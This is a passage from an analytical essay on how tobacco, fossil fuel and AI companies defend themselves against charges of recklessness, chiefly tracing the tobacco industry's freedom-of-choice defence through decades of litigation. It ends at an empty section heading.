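# How tobacco, fossil fuel and AI companies answer the charge of recklessness: personal choice, energy access and the race with China

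## What charge are these industries answering, and with what kinds of argument?

Cigarette makers, fossil fuel companies and developers of advanced artificial intelligence have all faced the charge of recklessness, which is that a company knew its business could do grave harm to other people and carried on because it was profitable. This goes further than saying that a product is dangerous, as many respectable products are, because the company's knowledge and gain make the danger a wrong.

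Much of the evidence against cigarette makers comes from their own internal documents. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016) recounts that a few thousand secret industry documents leaked in 1994 and that millions more were released from 1998 under a settlement with the attorneys general of 46 US states. The documents showed that companies had paid researchers, and even founded journals, to create doubt about the dangers of smoking. The case against oil companies is similar. *Intent in climate delay discourses* (Lamb and Mattila, 2025) cites ExxonMobil, which discussed the causes and risks of climate change internally while playing them down in public. Critics of AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google point instead to public warnings of catastrophe from leaders in the field, and ask why the same people keep building AI.

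The industries differ in who bears the risk, and this matters more than what they have in common. Smokers chiefly risk their own health, so a cigarette maker can at least try to argue that a person who fell ill had agreed to the risk, though secondhand smoke, addiction and the young age at which many people start all weaken that argument. Nobody can say the same of a family whose home floods as the climate warms, or of people who might be harmed by AI systems they have never used. Drivers choose to buy petrol and benefit from it, but they cannot consent on behalf of strangers, many of them not yet born. Fossil fuel companies and AI developers have therefore had to rely more on the argument that their work does enough good to justify the risk.

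### Legitimacy and frames

The charge threatens a company's legitimacy. The standard definition of legitimacy, from the sociologist Mark Suchman (1995), is a general perception or assumption that an organisation's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of the society around it. In *Organizational Legitimacy*, Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016) sort organisations into four states. Most are "accepted", meaning nobody thinks to question them. Some are "proper", meaning a regulator or another judge has assessed and approved them. Others are "debated", and a few are "illegitimate", meaning people think they should reform radically or cease to exist.

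Deephouse and colleagues also use an older distinction between performance challenges, which are claims that an organisation does its job badly, and value challenges, which are claims that the job itself is wrong. The charge of recklessness is mostly a value challenge, so a cheaper cigarette or a more reliable power plant does not answer it. The stakes are commercial as well as moral, because many customers and partners refuse to deal with a company they regard as illegitimate, while a legitimate company can run its affairs largely unquestioned. Deephouse and colleagues expect the debated state to be temporary and unstable, but cigarette makers have traded under challenge for decades.

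*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three forms of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy depends on the audience's own interests, moral legitimacy on its approval, and cognitive legitimacy on its taking the arrangement for granted. An oil company can appeal to all three at once by arguing that it provides jobs, that it brings power to the poor, and that modern life seems unthinkable without it.

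Much also depends on how people frame the dispute. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A full frame includes a problem, its cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American news, which presented a civil war abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their atheistic aggression as the wrong, and US support for the other side as the remedy.

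The same four functions apply to a smoker's lung cancer. In the plaintiff's frame, the problem is a deadly product, the cause is a company that hid what it knew, the judgement is recklessness, and the remedy is damages or regulation. The company can reply that the real problem is interference in private decisions, that the cause is a habit the smoker knowingly took up as an adult, that blaming the seller is unfair, and that the state should leave people alone. This reply is a counter-frame, a frame that answers a rival's, and the company can offer it without disputing any medical facts.

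Wording alone can change people's choices. Entman recounts an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes, one with a certain result and one a gamble, against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The certain result was chosen by 72 percent of people when it was described as 200 people saved, but by 22 percent when it was described as 400 people dead. Each group saw only one description, however, whereas people often hear both sides in a public quarrel. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influenced the audience.

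### Disputing the blame

A legitimizing counter-narrative is a public account that answers the charge by presenting the accused activity as rightful, necessary or good. It differs from denying that the harm exists and from manufacturing doubt, which means claiming that the science is unsettled and paying for work that makes it seem so. Those two strategies dispute facts about the harm, so evidence about the harm can eventually defeat them. A company with a counter-narrative can concede that its product damages lungs or melts glaciers and still maintain that it did nothing wrong. Its account still rests on factual premises that may be false, such as that smokers understood the risk or that coal is the cheapest way to bring power to a given village.

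Companies often use these strategies together, though they can conflict. If the science was unsettled, smokers could hardly have known the risk they supposedly accepted. Yet both claims can serve the same end. BMSG's *Personal responsibility rhetoric in tobacco- and obesity-related litigation, legislation and news coverage*, a project of media researchers and public health lawyers, describes the tobacco industry's insistence on personal responsibility as a way to avoid admitting its part in disease and to delay, dilute and block health policy. In climate politics, the campaigning news site DeSmog judged in *Despite Trump Actions, the Most Dangerous Climate Argument Today Isn’t Denial* (2026) that denial had become less central to the mainstream debate, even though President Trump's agenda is close to it, while opposition to carbon pricing, emissions standards and fossil fuel phaseouts remained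 strong.

### Excuses for a known wrong

The best-known account of how people justify conduct they know others condemn comes from research on teenage delinquents. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) observed that young offenders did not seem to reject conventional morality. Many felt guilt or shame, admired honest people, and had firm ideas about whom one must not rob. Sykes and Matza argued that moral rules have exceptions (killing is wrong, but not killing an enemy in combat), that criminal law recognises defences such as necessity and self-defence, and that delinquents stretch these exceptions further than the law or society would allow. Delinquents also learn these excuses beforehand, which helps make the offence possible.

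Sykes and Matza counted five such techniques. Each has a rough counterpart in the three industries.

| Technique | The delinquent's version | Nearest industry argument |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | Bad companions or a slum neighbourhood drove him to it | The smoker chose to smoke; consumers demand the fuel |
| Denial of injury | Nobody really got hurt | The science is unsettled (manufactured doubt, so not a counter-narrative) |
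| Denial of the victim | The victim had it coming, or is absent and unknown | The smoker knew the risk and has only himself to blame |
| Condemnation of the condemners | The police are corrupt and the teachers play favourites | Health campaigners want a "nanny state"; climate scientists are untrustworthy |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | He did it for his friends or his gang | Fossil fuels relieve energy poverty; America must beat China to advanced AI |

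The comparison with delinquents is an analogy, and in places a loose one. The delinquent who denies responsibility sees himself as a billiard ball, knocked about by circumstances. A cigarette maker instead points to the smoker's free choice, without claiming to be helpless. According to the reference work Tobacco in Australia, arguments from freedom of choice shift full responsibility onto individuals and negate the industry's role in fostering the habit. The argument about China is closer to the delinquent's, since a developer who invokes it often means that stopping would be futile while a rival carries on.

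In Sykes and Matza's account, higher loyalties are owed to a small circle, such as siblings, a gang or a clique, whose demands override those of society at large. A coal company or an AI developer instead claims to serve a wider good than its critics do, which makes the corporate version much harder to dismiss. Loyalty to a gang is a poor reason to rob a shop, but people without electricity have a real moral claim, and an argument on their behalf resembles the legal plea of necessity. Whether it excuses the harm from coal depends on whether the electricity reaches them and whether a less harmful source would serve.

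Sykes and Matza asked what an excuse does for the person who uses it. They set aside whether the excuse was valid, and did not hold that it must be false. They studied how offenders weaken disapproval of their acts, both other people's and their own, and said little about how an organised industry persuades a legislature.

### Dystopia and delay

*The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016), the study Smith and McDaniel were commenting on, roughly fills that gap. It analysed 65 papers on how the tobacco industry had fought taxes and marketing rules, and found that the industry's many arguments added up to one story. In that story, the proposed policy fails and brings on a dysfunctional future in which shops lose trade, smugglers prosper, governments face expensive lawsuits and officials bully ordinary citizens. The companies exaggerate the costs to everyone, play down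 or deny the expected health benefits, and barely mention their own lost profits.

The tobacco industry preferred other people to tell this story. Philip Morris wrote in a 1989 document that it would need "to talk in a variety of voices", including those of independent scientists, businessmen and the smoker. Ulucanlar and colleagues identified more than 50 industry alliances with groups that had no business connection to cigarettes, from trade unions opposed to excise taxes to women's groups concerned with domestic violence.

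Neutralization techniques excuse what a company has already done, whereas the policy dystopia model describes arguments that a coming regulation will do harm, which make the regulator the reckless party. The claim that restraint on AI would deprive the world of cures and growth works the same way.

The model also links arguments to actions, including lobbying, alliance-building, commissioned research, litigation and involvement in smuggling, and describes the industry's goals. Companies preferred to defeat a policy outright. Failing that, they tried to delay or weaken it, overturn it later, or avoid it through loopholes and noncompliance. They also tried to prevent future rules, for instance through preemption, in which a law at a higher level of government bars stricter laws below it. Even a partial success could benefit them. In 1993, tobacco companies delayed large pack warnings in Canada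 by 11 months by invoking trade agreements.

Ulucanlar and colleagues acknowledge that many of their sources were historical and that most concerned rich countries. Later studies have used their model more widely. Zatoński, Bertscher and colleagues (2025) drew on it to study South Africa in *Unpacking complexities surrounding tobacco control policy formulation and tobacco industry interference*, and *Industry strategies in the parliamentary process of adopting a sugar-sweetened beverage tax* applied an adapted version to the food industry.

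For fossil fuels the nearest equivalent is a typology by Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues (2020), in *Discourses of climate delay*. They collected arguments that accept climate change but justify doing little about it, working from their own expertise, from testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and from media in four countries. They ended up with 12, which they grouped by the question that each answers in the negative:

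- Is it our responsibility to act? Consumers should change their habits first, or China emits more, or other countries will take advantage of whoever leads.
- Are transformative changes necessary? New technology will arrive in time, or the fossil fuel industry is part of the solution, or voluntary measures will do.
- Is action desirable, given the costs? It will destroy jobs, hurt the poor or cost the government public support.
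- Is it still possible? Society cannot change that much, so it had better adapt.

The typology shows that the same company can use two arguments that work differently. Pointing at China shifts the duty to act onto someone else. The appeal to energy poverty accepts that someone could act but objects that acting would do more harm than good. Lamb and colleagues trace this appeal in the rhetoric of the coal company Peabody Energy, among others.

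Lamb and colleagues are also more generous than the tobacco researchers towards people who make such arguments, accepting that they may be speaking in good faith and may be partly right. In a summary for Carbon Brief, *How discourses of delay are used to slow climate action*, Lamb wrote that every delay argument contains "a grain of truth", without which it would probably not work. Pflieger and De Pryck objected in 2023 that a list of arguments is therefore not enough. A household worried about its heating bill and an oil lobbyist may use the same words about fairness, but only the lobbyist is trying to stop climate policy. In response, Lamb and Mattila proposed judging intent from a speaker's interests, behaviour and track record, in degrees of confidence.

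Those clues help identify who is being insincere, but they cannot settle whether an argument is sound, because a speaker with money at stake may still be right. A better check for soundness, taken from the typology, is whether someone who dwells on the costs of acting also counts the harm from failing to act and the benefits that change would bring. This check works equally well for arguments about a carbon price, a cigarette tax or an AI law.

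### Four tests of success

An argument can succeed before one audience and fail before another, so it helps to keep four measures apart:

- Verdicts: whether judges and juries hold a company liable, and how much they make it pay.
- Laws: whether legislatures pass, weaken, delay or block restraints on the industry.
- Votes and opinion: what people decide in elections and ballot measures, and what they tell pollsters.
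- Controlled message tests: experiments in which researchers assign people at random to read an argument, a rival argument or neither, and then compare their views.

Courts, state agencies, the public and the media can judge the same company differently because, according to Deephouse and colleagues, each has its own routine for judging an organisation. A jury decides a particular claim under a judge's instructions. A legislator weighs a rule for everyone, under pressure from lobbyists. A survey respondent may think about the matter for half a minute, and the answer can depend on how the question is worded. Entman cites a case in which a majority of Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. A company that the public despises could still win its lawsuits or keep the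 laws it wants.

A favourable outcome does not show that the argument caused it. In 1985, leaders in both chambers of one US state's legislature initially supported a bill to raise the cigarette tax. It passed the House but died in the Senate after what Ulucanlar and colleagues describe as intense lobbying by the industry. The senators may have found the industry's arguments persuasive, or money or personal connections may have swayed them. The outcome alone cannot tell us which. In Canada, R.J. Reynolds set up both an anti-smuggling front group and a company that maintained its own smuggling networks. The industry then got a tax rise reversed by arguing that high taxes feed smuggling, and the smuggling it had taken part in helped that argument succeed.

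Message tests come closest to isolating an argument's effect because they randomly assign who hears it. But the tests are artificial, since people usually hear the argument only briefly and the tests record survey answers rather than votes or verdicts. Defeats are as hard to interpret as victories, because an argument that a court or legislature eventually rejects may have protected a company for many profitable years before that.

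## How did cigarette makers turn smoking into the smoker's choice?

The freedom-of-choice defence is the claim that adults who knew the risks chose to smoke, so the maker is not to blame and the state should not interfere. Cigarette makers adopted it fairly late. In the 1950s and early 1960s they mostly denied that smoking was harmful, so they had little use for the argument that smokers had accepted the harm.

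### From denial to responsibility

The best evidence on timing comes from two studies by the same seven researchers, at least two of whom, Richard Daynard and Mark Gottlieb, had long taken the smokers' side in litigation. *Cigarettes Become a Dangerous Product* (Dorfman, Cheyne and colleagues, 2014) examined national newspapers, congressional records and tobacco industry documents from 1952 to 1965 and found almost no talk of personal responsibility in the early debate. Berkeley Media Studies Group's *Framing health* (2013), a press release on the study, reports that more than three quarters of the industry documents denied that cigarettes harm health. Industry spokesmen argued that cancer has complex causes and needs more research, and they praised the "feeling of well-being and refreshment" that smoking gave. Newspapers and legislators debated how the government should act, and only the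 companies questioned, in internal papers, whether it should act at all.

*Tobacco and the invention of quitting* recounts that scientists in the 1950s often attributed the danger to smoking too much, which placed some responsibility on smokers even then. A study group formed by the US Public Health Service concluded that "excessive" smoking caused lung cancer, and the Surgeon General used the same word in testimony in 1957. A warning against excess implies that smokers control how much they smoke, which left an opening for the companies to argue later that smoking was the smoker's choice.

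The second study, *The Origins of Personal Responsibility Rhetoric in News Coverage* (Mejia, Dorfman and colleagues, 2014), examined 793 news articles about the tobacco industry published from 1966 to 1991. It found that 210 of them, or 26 percent, framed smoking as a matter of personal responsibility. In the mid-1960s, the industry's public relations began to draw on two legal ideas, "assumption of the risk" (the smoker had accepted the danger) and "common knowledge" (everybody knew of it). Industry representatives did not regularly use explicit responsibility arguments in the news until 1977. By the mid-1980s, these arguments dominated their public case. Of the 210 articles, 17 percent appeared in 1988, the year a jury heard the suit over the death of Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker.

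These dates suggest that the companies did not simply borrow the language of the Reagan years, since they were using it before Reagan took office. Exactly when they started is less certain. Mejia's (2014) blog post about the research, *Food industry messaging pulled from Big Tobacco playbook*, dates the appeal to personal freedom to the early 1970s and the appeal to informed choice to the 1980s, when smokers and their families were suing the companies. The early 1970s date does not fit the count of articles, but the count covers only news coverage, and companies may well have tried the argument elsewhere first.

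### Unproven, yet known to everyone

The defence rested on assumption of risk, the doctrine that a person who knowingly accepts a danger cannot recover damages, or recovers less, for the resulting injury. In a 1999 opinion piece, *Casting blame on the tobacco victim*, Daynard and Gottlieb write that the traditional doctrine required a company to prove that the smoker personally understood the risk, encountered it voluntarily and was willing to accept it. General awareness that smoking is unhealthy was not supposed to be enough, because courts in product cases usually asked whether the person understood the specific danger that caused the injury.

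The common knowledge argument, by contrast, depended on what ordinary people know, whatever the plaintiff had known, and it could keep a cigarette from counting as a defective product. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body whose summaries of the law carry weight with judges, wrote in a published comment that a product is unreasonably dangerous only if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. It gave the example of good tobacco, which was not unreasonably dangerous "merely because the effects of smoking may be harmful".

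Both ideas clashed with the companies' public claim that the harm was unproven. According to Daynard and Gottlieb, a company first denied that cigarettes had caused the disease, then fell back on the smoker's choice if the medical evidence proved too strong. Lawyers often argue in the alternative like this, and the law allows it.

The companies' lawyers even had an answer for smokers who had doubted the danger. Risi and Proctor, in *Big tobacco focuses on the facts to hide the truth*, quote a 1985 report that the law firm Jones, Day, Reavis & Pogue wrote for R.J. Reynolds. The report suggested that if a smoker in the 1960s had weighed the alleged risks and found them unconvincing, addiction was irrelevant because he had no reason to quit. By this reasoning, the company was not to blame whether a smoker had believed the warnings and accepted the danger or had trusted the companies and never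 wanted to stop.

Warning labels made it easier for cigarette makers to question whether smoking was harmful while arguing that smokers knew the risk. Congress required the first American label in 1965, and it appeared on packs the next year. It read "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The original proposals had named cancer, heart disease and death. According to *Warning Labels as a Public Health Intervention*, the industry used political pressure to get the weaker wording, and it also won a bar on state and local warnings. Because the label said "may", a company could point out that the government itself had not called the harm certain, and it could still tell a jury that the plaintiff had been warned on every pack.

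Cummings, Gdanski and colleagues (2019), in *Assumption of Risk and the Role of Health Warnings Labels*, reviewed once-secret company records from 1964, before the law passed. They concluded that cigarette makers had manipulated the language of warnings to protect themselves in litigation. Daynard and Gottlieb note that federal labelling law also blocked most claims that a company had negligently failed to warn smokers from 1969 onwards. Companies could therefore use the warning as evidence of what a plaintiff knew, while the plaintiff often could not argue that it should have been better.

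*Young Adults' Perceptions of Cigarette Warning Labels* reports that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive advertising, concluded in 1981 that the existing cigarette warning was outdated, abstract and too familiar, and that it told people too little about the hazards. In 1984 Congress replaced it with four rotating messages, one of which stated that smoking causes lung cancer.

### One phrase, two meanings

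Cigarette companies rarely used the phrase "personal responsibility" and preferred "freedom of choice". Friedman, Cheyne and colleagues (2015), in *Tobacco industry use of personal responsibility rhetoric in public relations and litigation*, found that the companies used "freedom of choice" in two senses. In public relations it meant the right to smoke without interference, while in litigation it meant that people who chose to smoke were solely to blame for their injuries. Friedman and colleagues argue that the courtroom meaning also influenced the public one and helped the companies shift responsibility onto their customers.

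Both meanings rest on the premise that smoking is the voluntary act of an informed adult. That premise can support the argument that the state should leave smokers alone, or that nobody else should pay when they fall ill. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, a philosophical paper on diseases linked to lifestyle, explains that if people are responsible for what they consume and for the consequences, it becomes harder to justify taxes or limits that impose costs on them and restrict their choices.

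Yet a person can accept either conclusion without the other. An adult may have every right to buy a used car, but a dealer who turned back the odometer still owes him money. Similarly, a right to smoke does not settle who should pay when the seller has lied about cigarettes. Using the same phrase for both conclusions makes this difference hard to see. By saying "you are free to choose," which sounds respectful, a company could suggest the harsher claim that "your cancer is your own fault" without stating it.

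Presenting smoking as a matter of liberty also brought in allies who had no interest in defending cigarettes themselves. Tobacco in Australia describes how the industry used this argument to enlist civil libertarians, media interests and other businesses against regulation. The industry relied heavily on two messages. One was the "nanny state", a label for governments or health groups that supposedly treat adults like children. The other was the slippery slope, the warning that a rule for cigarettes would soon spread to other products. In 1972 the chairman of Rothmans of Pall Mall in Australia objected to warning labels by asking whether butter, milk and liquor would need them next. Decades later, British American Tobacco fought plain packaging in New Zealand with an advertisement showing a fridge full of beer bottles with plain labels.

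In 1994, R.J. Reynolds secretly set up a US coalition, Get Government Off Our Back, to oppose federal tobacco rules. *The Creation of Industry Front Groups* (Apollonio and Bero, 2007) uses internal documents to show the company's role. Legislators and members of the public supported the coalition without knowing who was behind it, so people who thought they were joining a general protest against regulation were also helping a cigarette maker.

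Other efforts to speak for smokers had little success. Australia's Tobacco and Alcohol Party, launched in 2011 as a "voice for choice", had 31 members on its official Facebook page that August and was no longer on the site by the end of 2016. The companies benefited more from their own programmes against youth smoking, which helped them avoid stricter laws. According to Tobacco in Australia, these programmes presented smoking as an adult choice and left out the health dangers, and there is no evidence that they reduced smoking. Calling smoking a choice for adults may even make it more attractive to teenagers.

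### Blaming the smoker without saying so

In court, company lawyers learned to argue that smoking was the smoker's choice without using the argument's best-known words. Around 1983 the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon ran mock trials to prepare for Cipollone and other coming suits. It summarised the results as "the well-prepared plaintiff tries us; we try the plaintiff". Jurors tended to favour the smoker when they thought about corporate misconduct, and the company when they thought about the smoker's own choices and history.

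Risi and Proctor tested whether that strategy could still be seen in later trials. They collected both sides' closing arguments from 159 Florida trials held between 2008 and 2016, 318 arguments in all, with more than ten million words from each side. The cases were individual suits that followed the break-up of a large class action, *Engle*. Risi and Proctor compared the two sides with two measures. The first is the share of a word's uses that came from the smokers' lawyers, adjusted for the length of the speeches, and it picks out words that one side avoids. The second is the probability that a randomly picked smoker's lawyer used the word more often than a randomly picked company lawyer, which shows whether a difference holds across many trials or comes from one lawyer's habits.

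The smokers' lawyers accounted for about 94 percent of the uses of "customer", a word that ties the smoker to a seller, and 85 percent of the uses of "killed". Company lawyers preferred to say that the smoker had "passed away". The smokers' lawyers talked about "they", usually meaning the companies, while the company lawyers said "he" and "she". If one speech were chosen at random from each side, there was a 96 percent chance that the one from the smokers' side used "they" more.

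The phrase "free choice" appeared 450 times in the smokers' closing arguments and only 32 times in the companies'. The smokers' lawyers had taken it over with the help of a 1980 memo that read, "We can't defend continued smoking as 'free choice' if the person was 'addicted.'" Risi and Proctor attribute the memo to the Tobacco Institute, the companies' trade association, while Daynard and Gottlieb attribute it to Philip Morris. Company lawyers avoided this problem by talking about decisions, risks and enjoyment, and by conceding that cigarettes can be addictive while disputing that the smoker in the case was addicted. They argued that a smoker who had quit could never have been addicted, and that one who hadn't must have lacked motivation.

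Cigarette makers also used the family's concern as evidence that the smoker, not the company, had been reckless. Earlier defence teams had often hired historians to testify that everyone knew about the dangers. In the Florida trials, lawyers frequently relied instead on relatives who had urged the smoker to stop, such as a husband who had nagged or a daughter who had begged. Mock jurors in the 1980s had rated Rose Cipollone and her family as by far the best witnesses for the companies. One Florida defence lawyer told the jury that a smoker had not even tried to quit "in the face of begging and encouragement from his children".

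Proctor has testified for plaintiffs, which influences the commentary more than it does the word counts. The Florida cases required smokers to show that addiction had caused their illness, so arguments about addiction were probably more prominent there than in other tobacco trials. Risi and Proctor did not test which words helped win cases.

### Was it a free choice?

Even people who distrust cigarette companies can take the liberal argument for personal choice seriously. Adults ride motorcycles, climb mountains and drink whisky, and a free society lets them decide whether the pleasure is worth the danger. Treating them as capable of that decision also means holding them responsible for it. If a smoker who knew the risk can make the seller pay, part of the cost will probably fall on other customers who took the same risk and accepted the consequences. A Cato Institute paper compares the smoker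 to a skier who breaks his leg and sues. The skier's claim fails because he knew skiing was risky and went anyway.

Many smokers agree that smoking is their own choice. In the focus group study *Older smokers could be the strongest supporters for U.S. government regulation*, one man said, "I can't blame the tobacco companies; it is still me." Companies could also point to people who had quit. James Johnston, a former chief executive of R.J. Reynolds, asked how cigarettes could be addictive when almost 43 million Americans had quit.

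But people also quit heroin, as Daynard and Gottlieb point out, and nobody concludes that heroin is not addictive. Addiction makes quitting harder but not impossible, so it weakens the claim of free choice without disproving it. A 1980 British American Tobacco document went further, saying that many people kept smoking because they could not give it up, and that "They can no longer be said to make an adult choice." The skier, by contrast, can switch to another sport without going through withdrawal.

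Most adult smokers also started before they were legally adults. In one Louisiana case, the plaintiff had allegedly become addicted at 12 or 13. The companies' argument assumes that an adult decided to smoke, but these people made that decision as minors. A defender can reply that they kept smoking as adults who knew better. Many did, but they were already addicted to nicotine by then, so the reply doesn't avoid the problem of addiction.

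The third objection concerns information. Daynard and Gottlieb cite a survey of more than 3,000 adults in which only 40 percent of current smokers believed their risk of cancer was higher than average, and only 29 percent believed this about heart attacks. Even among heavy smokers, the figures were 49 and 39 percent. People can evidently know that smoking is dangerous and still not believe that it endangers them. But people are often too optimistic about their own health, so the survey does not prove that the companies misled them. The stronger evidence is what the companies knew and concealed. A Brown & Williamson lawyer wrote in 1963 that the firm was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug", yet for decades the industry went on denying to customers and Congress that nicotine was addictive.

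These objections accept that informed adults should decide for themselves, but argue that many smokers were not informed, not adults or not free to stop. Kersch argues in *Smoking, Progressive Liberalism, and the Law* that the industry's opponents struggled against arguments from autonomy until they recast a paternalist wish to protect people from themselves as scientific claims about ignorance and addiction. He may be right about some campaigners' motives, but the claims should still be judged on the evidence. Deception also troubles people who are not paternalists. The Center for Global Development criticizes the companies by quoting the economist Milton Friedman's condition that a business seek profit "without deception or fraud".

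The objections weaken the free-choice argument more in court than in public debate. A company that lied to a smoker about addiction is in a poor position to blame him for becoming addicted, but its lie does not give the state grounds to stop a well-informed adult from buying cigarettes. The objection about concealment also weakens over time. Someone who started smoking at thirty last year can hardly claim that the industry hid lung cancer from her, though she may find it as hard to quit as earlier smokers did.

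## How well did freedom of choice protect cigarette makers?

For about forty years, the companies paid no damages to smokers in American courts. Patients with lung cancer began suing in the mid-1950s, and Rabin (2008), in *Tobacco Control Strategies*, counts more than 200 failed claims between then and the early 1990s. Other counts are higher. Levin (1987), in *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation*, reported the companies' boast that they had never lost a verdict or paid anything to settle in nearly 300 suits. The reference article *Tobacco Litigation Trials* counts 300 to 800 plaintiffs and adds that the few who won at trial all lost on appeal.

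Juries decided few of the suits, although Robert Levy of the Cato Institute credited the cigarette makers' record to jurors, who in his account repeatedly concluded that smokers were responsible for their own losses. According to *Tobacco Litigation Trials*, fewer than 30 suits went to trial, so even on its lowest count of suits filed, more than nine in ten ended before a jury could consider anyone's choices.

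Many plaintiffs probably ran out of money first. HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, an appendix to the US Surgeon General's 2014 report on smoking, describes a defence strategy of deliberately creating great and unnecessary expense for anyone who sued. State legislatures also helped the companies. Daynard and Gottlieb write that a 1987 California law blocked suits by individual smokers for ten years, and that a 1993 Texas law, which industry agents may have drafted, effectively banned them. In those states the companies did not need to persuade a jury that smoking was a free choice.

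The freedom-of-choice argument probably helped cigarette makers with juries. Levin contrasts the cigarette companies with the asbestos maker Manville and A.H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device. Product liability suits drove both into bankruptcy. Cigarettes killed far more people, but an asbestos worker could more easily than a smoker say that nobody had warned him.

### Rose Cipollone's 80 percent

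The Cipollone case shows how the freedom-of-choice argument worked on a jury that had also heard evidence of the companies' misconduct. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*, the appeals judge Becker (1990) recounts that Rose Cipollone was born in 1925 and started smoking in 1942 with Chesterfields, made by Liggett. A 1952 advertisement urged people to "play safe" with Chesterfields and cited a medical specialist who had found no harm to smokers' noses and throats. She later switched to filter cigarettes, partly because she thought they were safer.

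Her husband had told her since 1947 that smoking was bad for her, and he showed her news reports about cancer. A cough once worried her so much that she prayed not to get the disease. But she testified that she had believed "tobacco companies wouldn't do anything that was really going to kill you". She kept smoking until surgeons removed her lung in 1982, and then smoked in secret for a time. She died in 1984, a year after filing the suit, and her husband continued it.

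In 1988, a jury found that Liggett should have warned smokers before 1966 and that its failure to do so had contributed to Rose Cipollone's death. It also found that she had known the danger and chosen to smoke, and assigned her 80 percent of the responsibility. Comparative fault, which divides responsibility by percentage, might have left her family a fifth of the damages, but New Jersey gave nothing to a plaintiff who was more than 50 percent at fault, so the failure-to-warn claim brought in no money. The jury separately awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett's advertisements had amounted to a promise of safety that the company broke. Her share of the fault did not reduce that award.

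Secrecy cannot fully explain this verdict, because the jurors saw some of the industry's secrets. The encyclopedia article *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* mentions a 1961 Liggett report that described cigarette ingredients as "cancer-causing" and "poisonous". The trial judge, H. Lee Sarokin, had ruled that the jury could find a conspiracy "vast in its scope, devious in its purpose and devastating in its results", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge Allows Tobacco Firms' Trial to Continue*. The jury nevertheless cleared the companies of fraud and conspiracy, according to a Tulane Law Review article, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc*.

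However, an earlier ruling had held that the federal labelling act shielded the companies from claims about their advertising and warnings after 1965. When the jury compared fault, it therefore could not weigh what the companies had done after that date, but it could hold Cipollone's later smoking against her. Becker called this an unacceptable imbalance and ordered a new trial on the warning claim, in which only her conduct before 1966 would count towards her fault.

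His court also threw out the $400,000. It held that Liggett should have been allowed to prove that Cipollone had not believed its advertisements, because a promise she disbelieved could not have been part of her reason for buying. In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled that labelling law blocked some of the family's claims but allowed others, including fraud, to proceed. The family then dropped the case without collecting anything.

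Her lawyer, Marc Edell, warned her at the start that suits against the industry had financially ruined many plaintiffs, according to EBSCO. After the verdict, the two sides went back to court over about $235,000 in expenses such as transcripts and witnesses' travel, the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. A partial victory on fault was very valuable to companies that could afford to keep litigating.

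### Angry jurors and states that had never smoked

The documents leaked in 1994 gave plaintiffs much stronger evidence that the companies had deceived smokers about addiction. In 1996 a Florida jury awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter and his wife, even though Carter had told the jurors, "I am responsible. I bought Lucky Strikes." In another trial that year, *Rogers v. American Tobacco*, the jury did not see the same evidence of misconduct and found that the smoker had assumed the risk. Daynard and Gottlieb suggest that evidence of fraud may explain the different verdicts, though the smokers and their lawyers also differed.

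The company in Carter's trial had waived its right to have the damages reduced by his share of the fault. Daynard and Gottlieb think it hoped that jurors who blamed the smoker even a little would, with no compromise available, find entirely for the company. The strategy failed then and in the next three trials that smokers won. A smoker's own decisions matter less when jurors turn to punishing the company, as two juries did in early 1999. In February a San Francisco jury that its foreman described as angry awarded Patricia Henley $1.5 million for her lung cancer and $50 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. The next month a Portland jury awarded the family of Jesse Williams $800,000 and a further $79.5 million in punitive damages.

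Appeals courts reversed several of these early verdicts, as they had often done before. According to Fox News' *Timeline of Tobacco Litigation*, they had overturned the verdicts of all three individual smokers who won cases over ordinary cigarettes before Henley, although Florida's supreme court later restored Carter's. Still, by December 1999, when Daynard and Gottlieb wrote, plaintiffs had won nearly half of the trials in the previous three years, after decades of almost unbroken defeat.

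State governments found a way to sue cigarette makers without having to defend a smoker's choices. Beginning with Mississippi in 1994, they sought repayment of what they had spent on medical care for poor people made ill by smoking. Because the plaintiff was a state rather than a smoker, the companies could not blame it for choosing to smoke. By June 1997, 39 states were suing.

Levy, writing for the Cato Institute, objected that the states' suits discarded individual responsibility whenever the patient was on Medicaid, the public health programme for the poor. If a company owed a smoker nothing because he had accepted the risk, it seems odd that it should owe the state for treating his cancer. States had also taxed cigarettes for decades while knowing the danger. But taxpayers had never agreed to pay for the illness. Courts never fully resolved the question because the industry settled the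 suits.

Under the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, the five major companies promised the states more than $200 billion over 25 years. The companies recovered much of the cost from smokers, whom they had blamed for becoming ill. Rabin cites an estimate that the settlement added 39 cents to the price of a pack, and consumption per adult fell by 7.9 percent between 1998 and 1999.

The companies also avoided stricter terms. According to HHS, a 1997 settlement plan and the Senate bill that followed it would have brought federal regulation of tobacco and penalties of up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall far enough. The bill failed in Congress, and the 1998 agreement included neither measure. The industry could still block a law even as its defence in court was weakening, and it did so more through political influence than through arguments about choice.

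In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled, in a case brought by the federal government, that the major companies had broken racketeering law by deceiving the public for decades. Because the charge was deception, the companies could not answer it by saying that individual smokers had chosen to smoke. An appeals court upheld most of her ruling in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2010. But Thompson Coburn, a law firm for the defence, reports a "zero-damages result" in what it calls a $280 billion case. The companies owed that result to an earlier appeal ruling that the part of the racketeering law the government relied on did not allow it to take past profits.

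### Florida's smokers, one at a time

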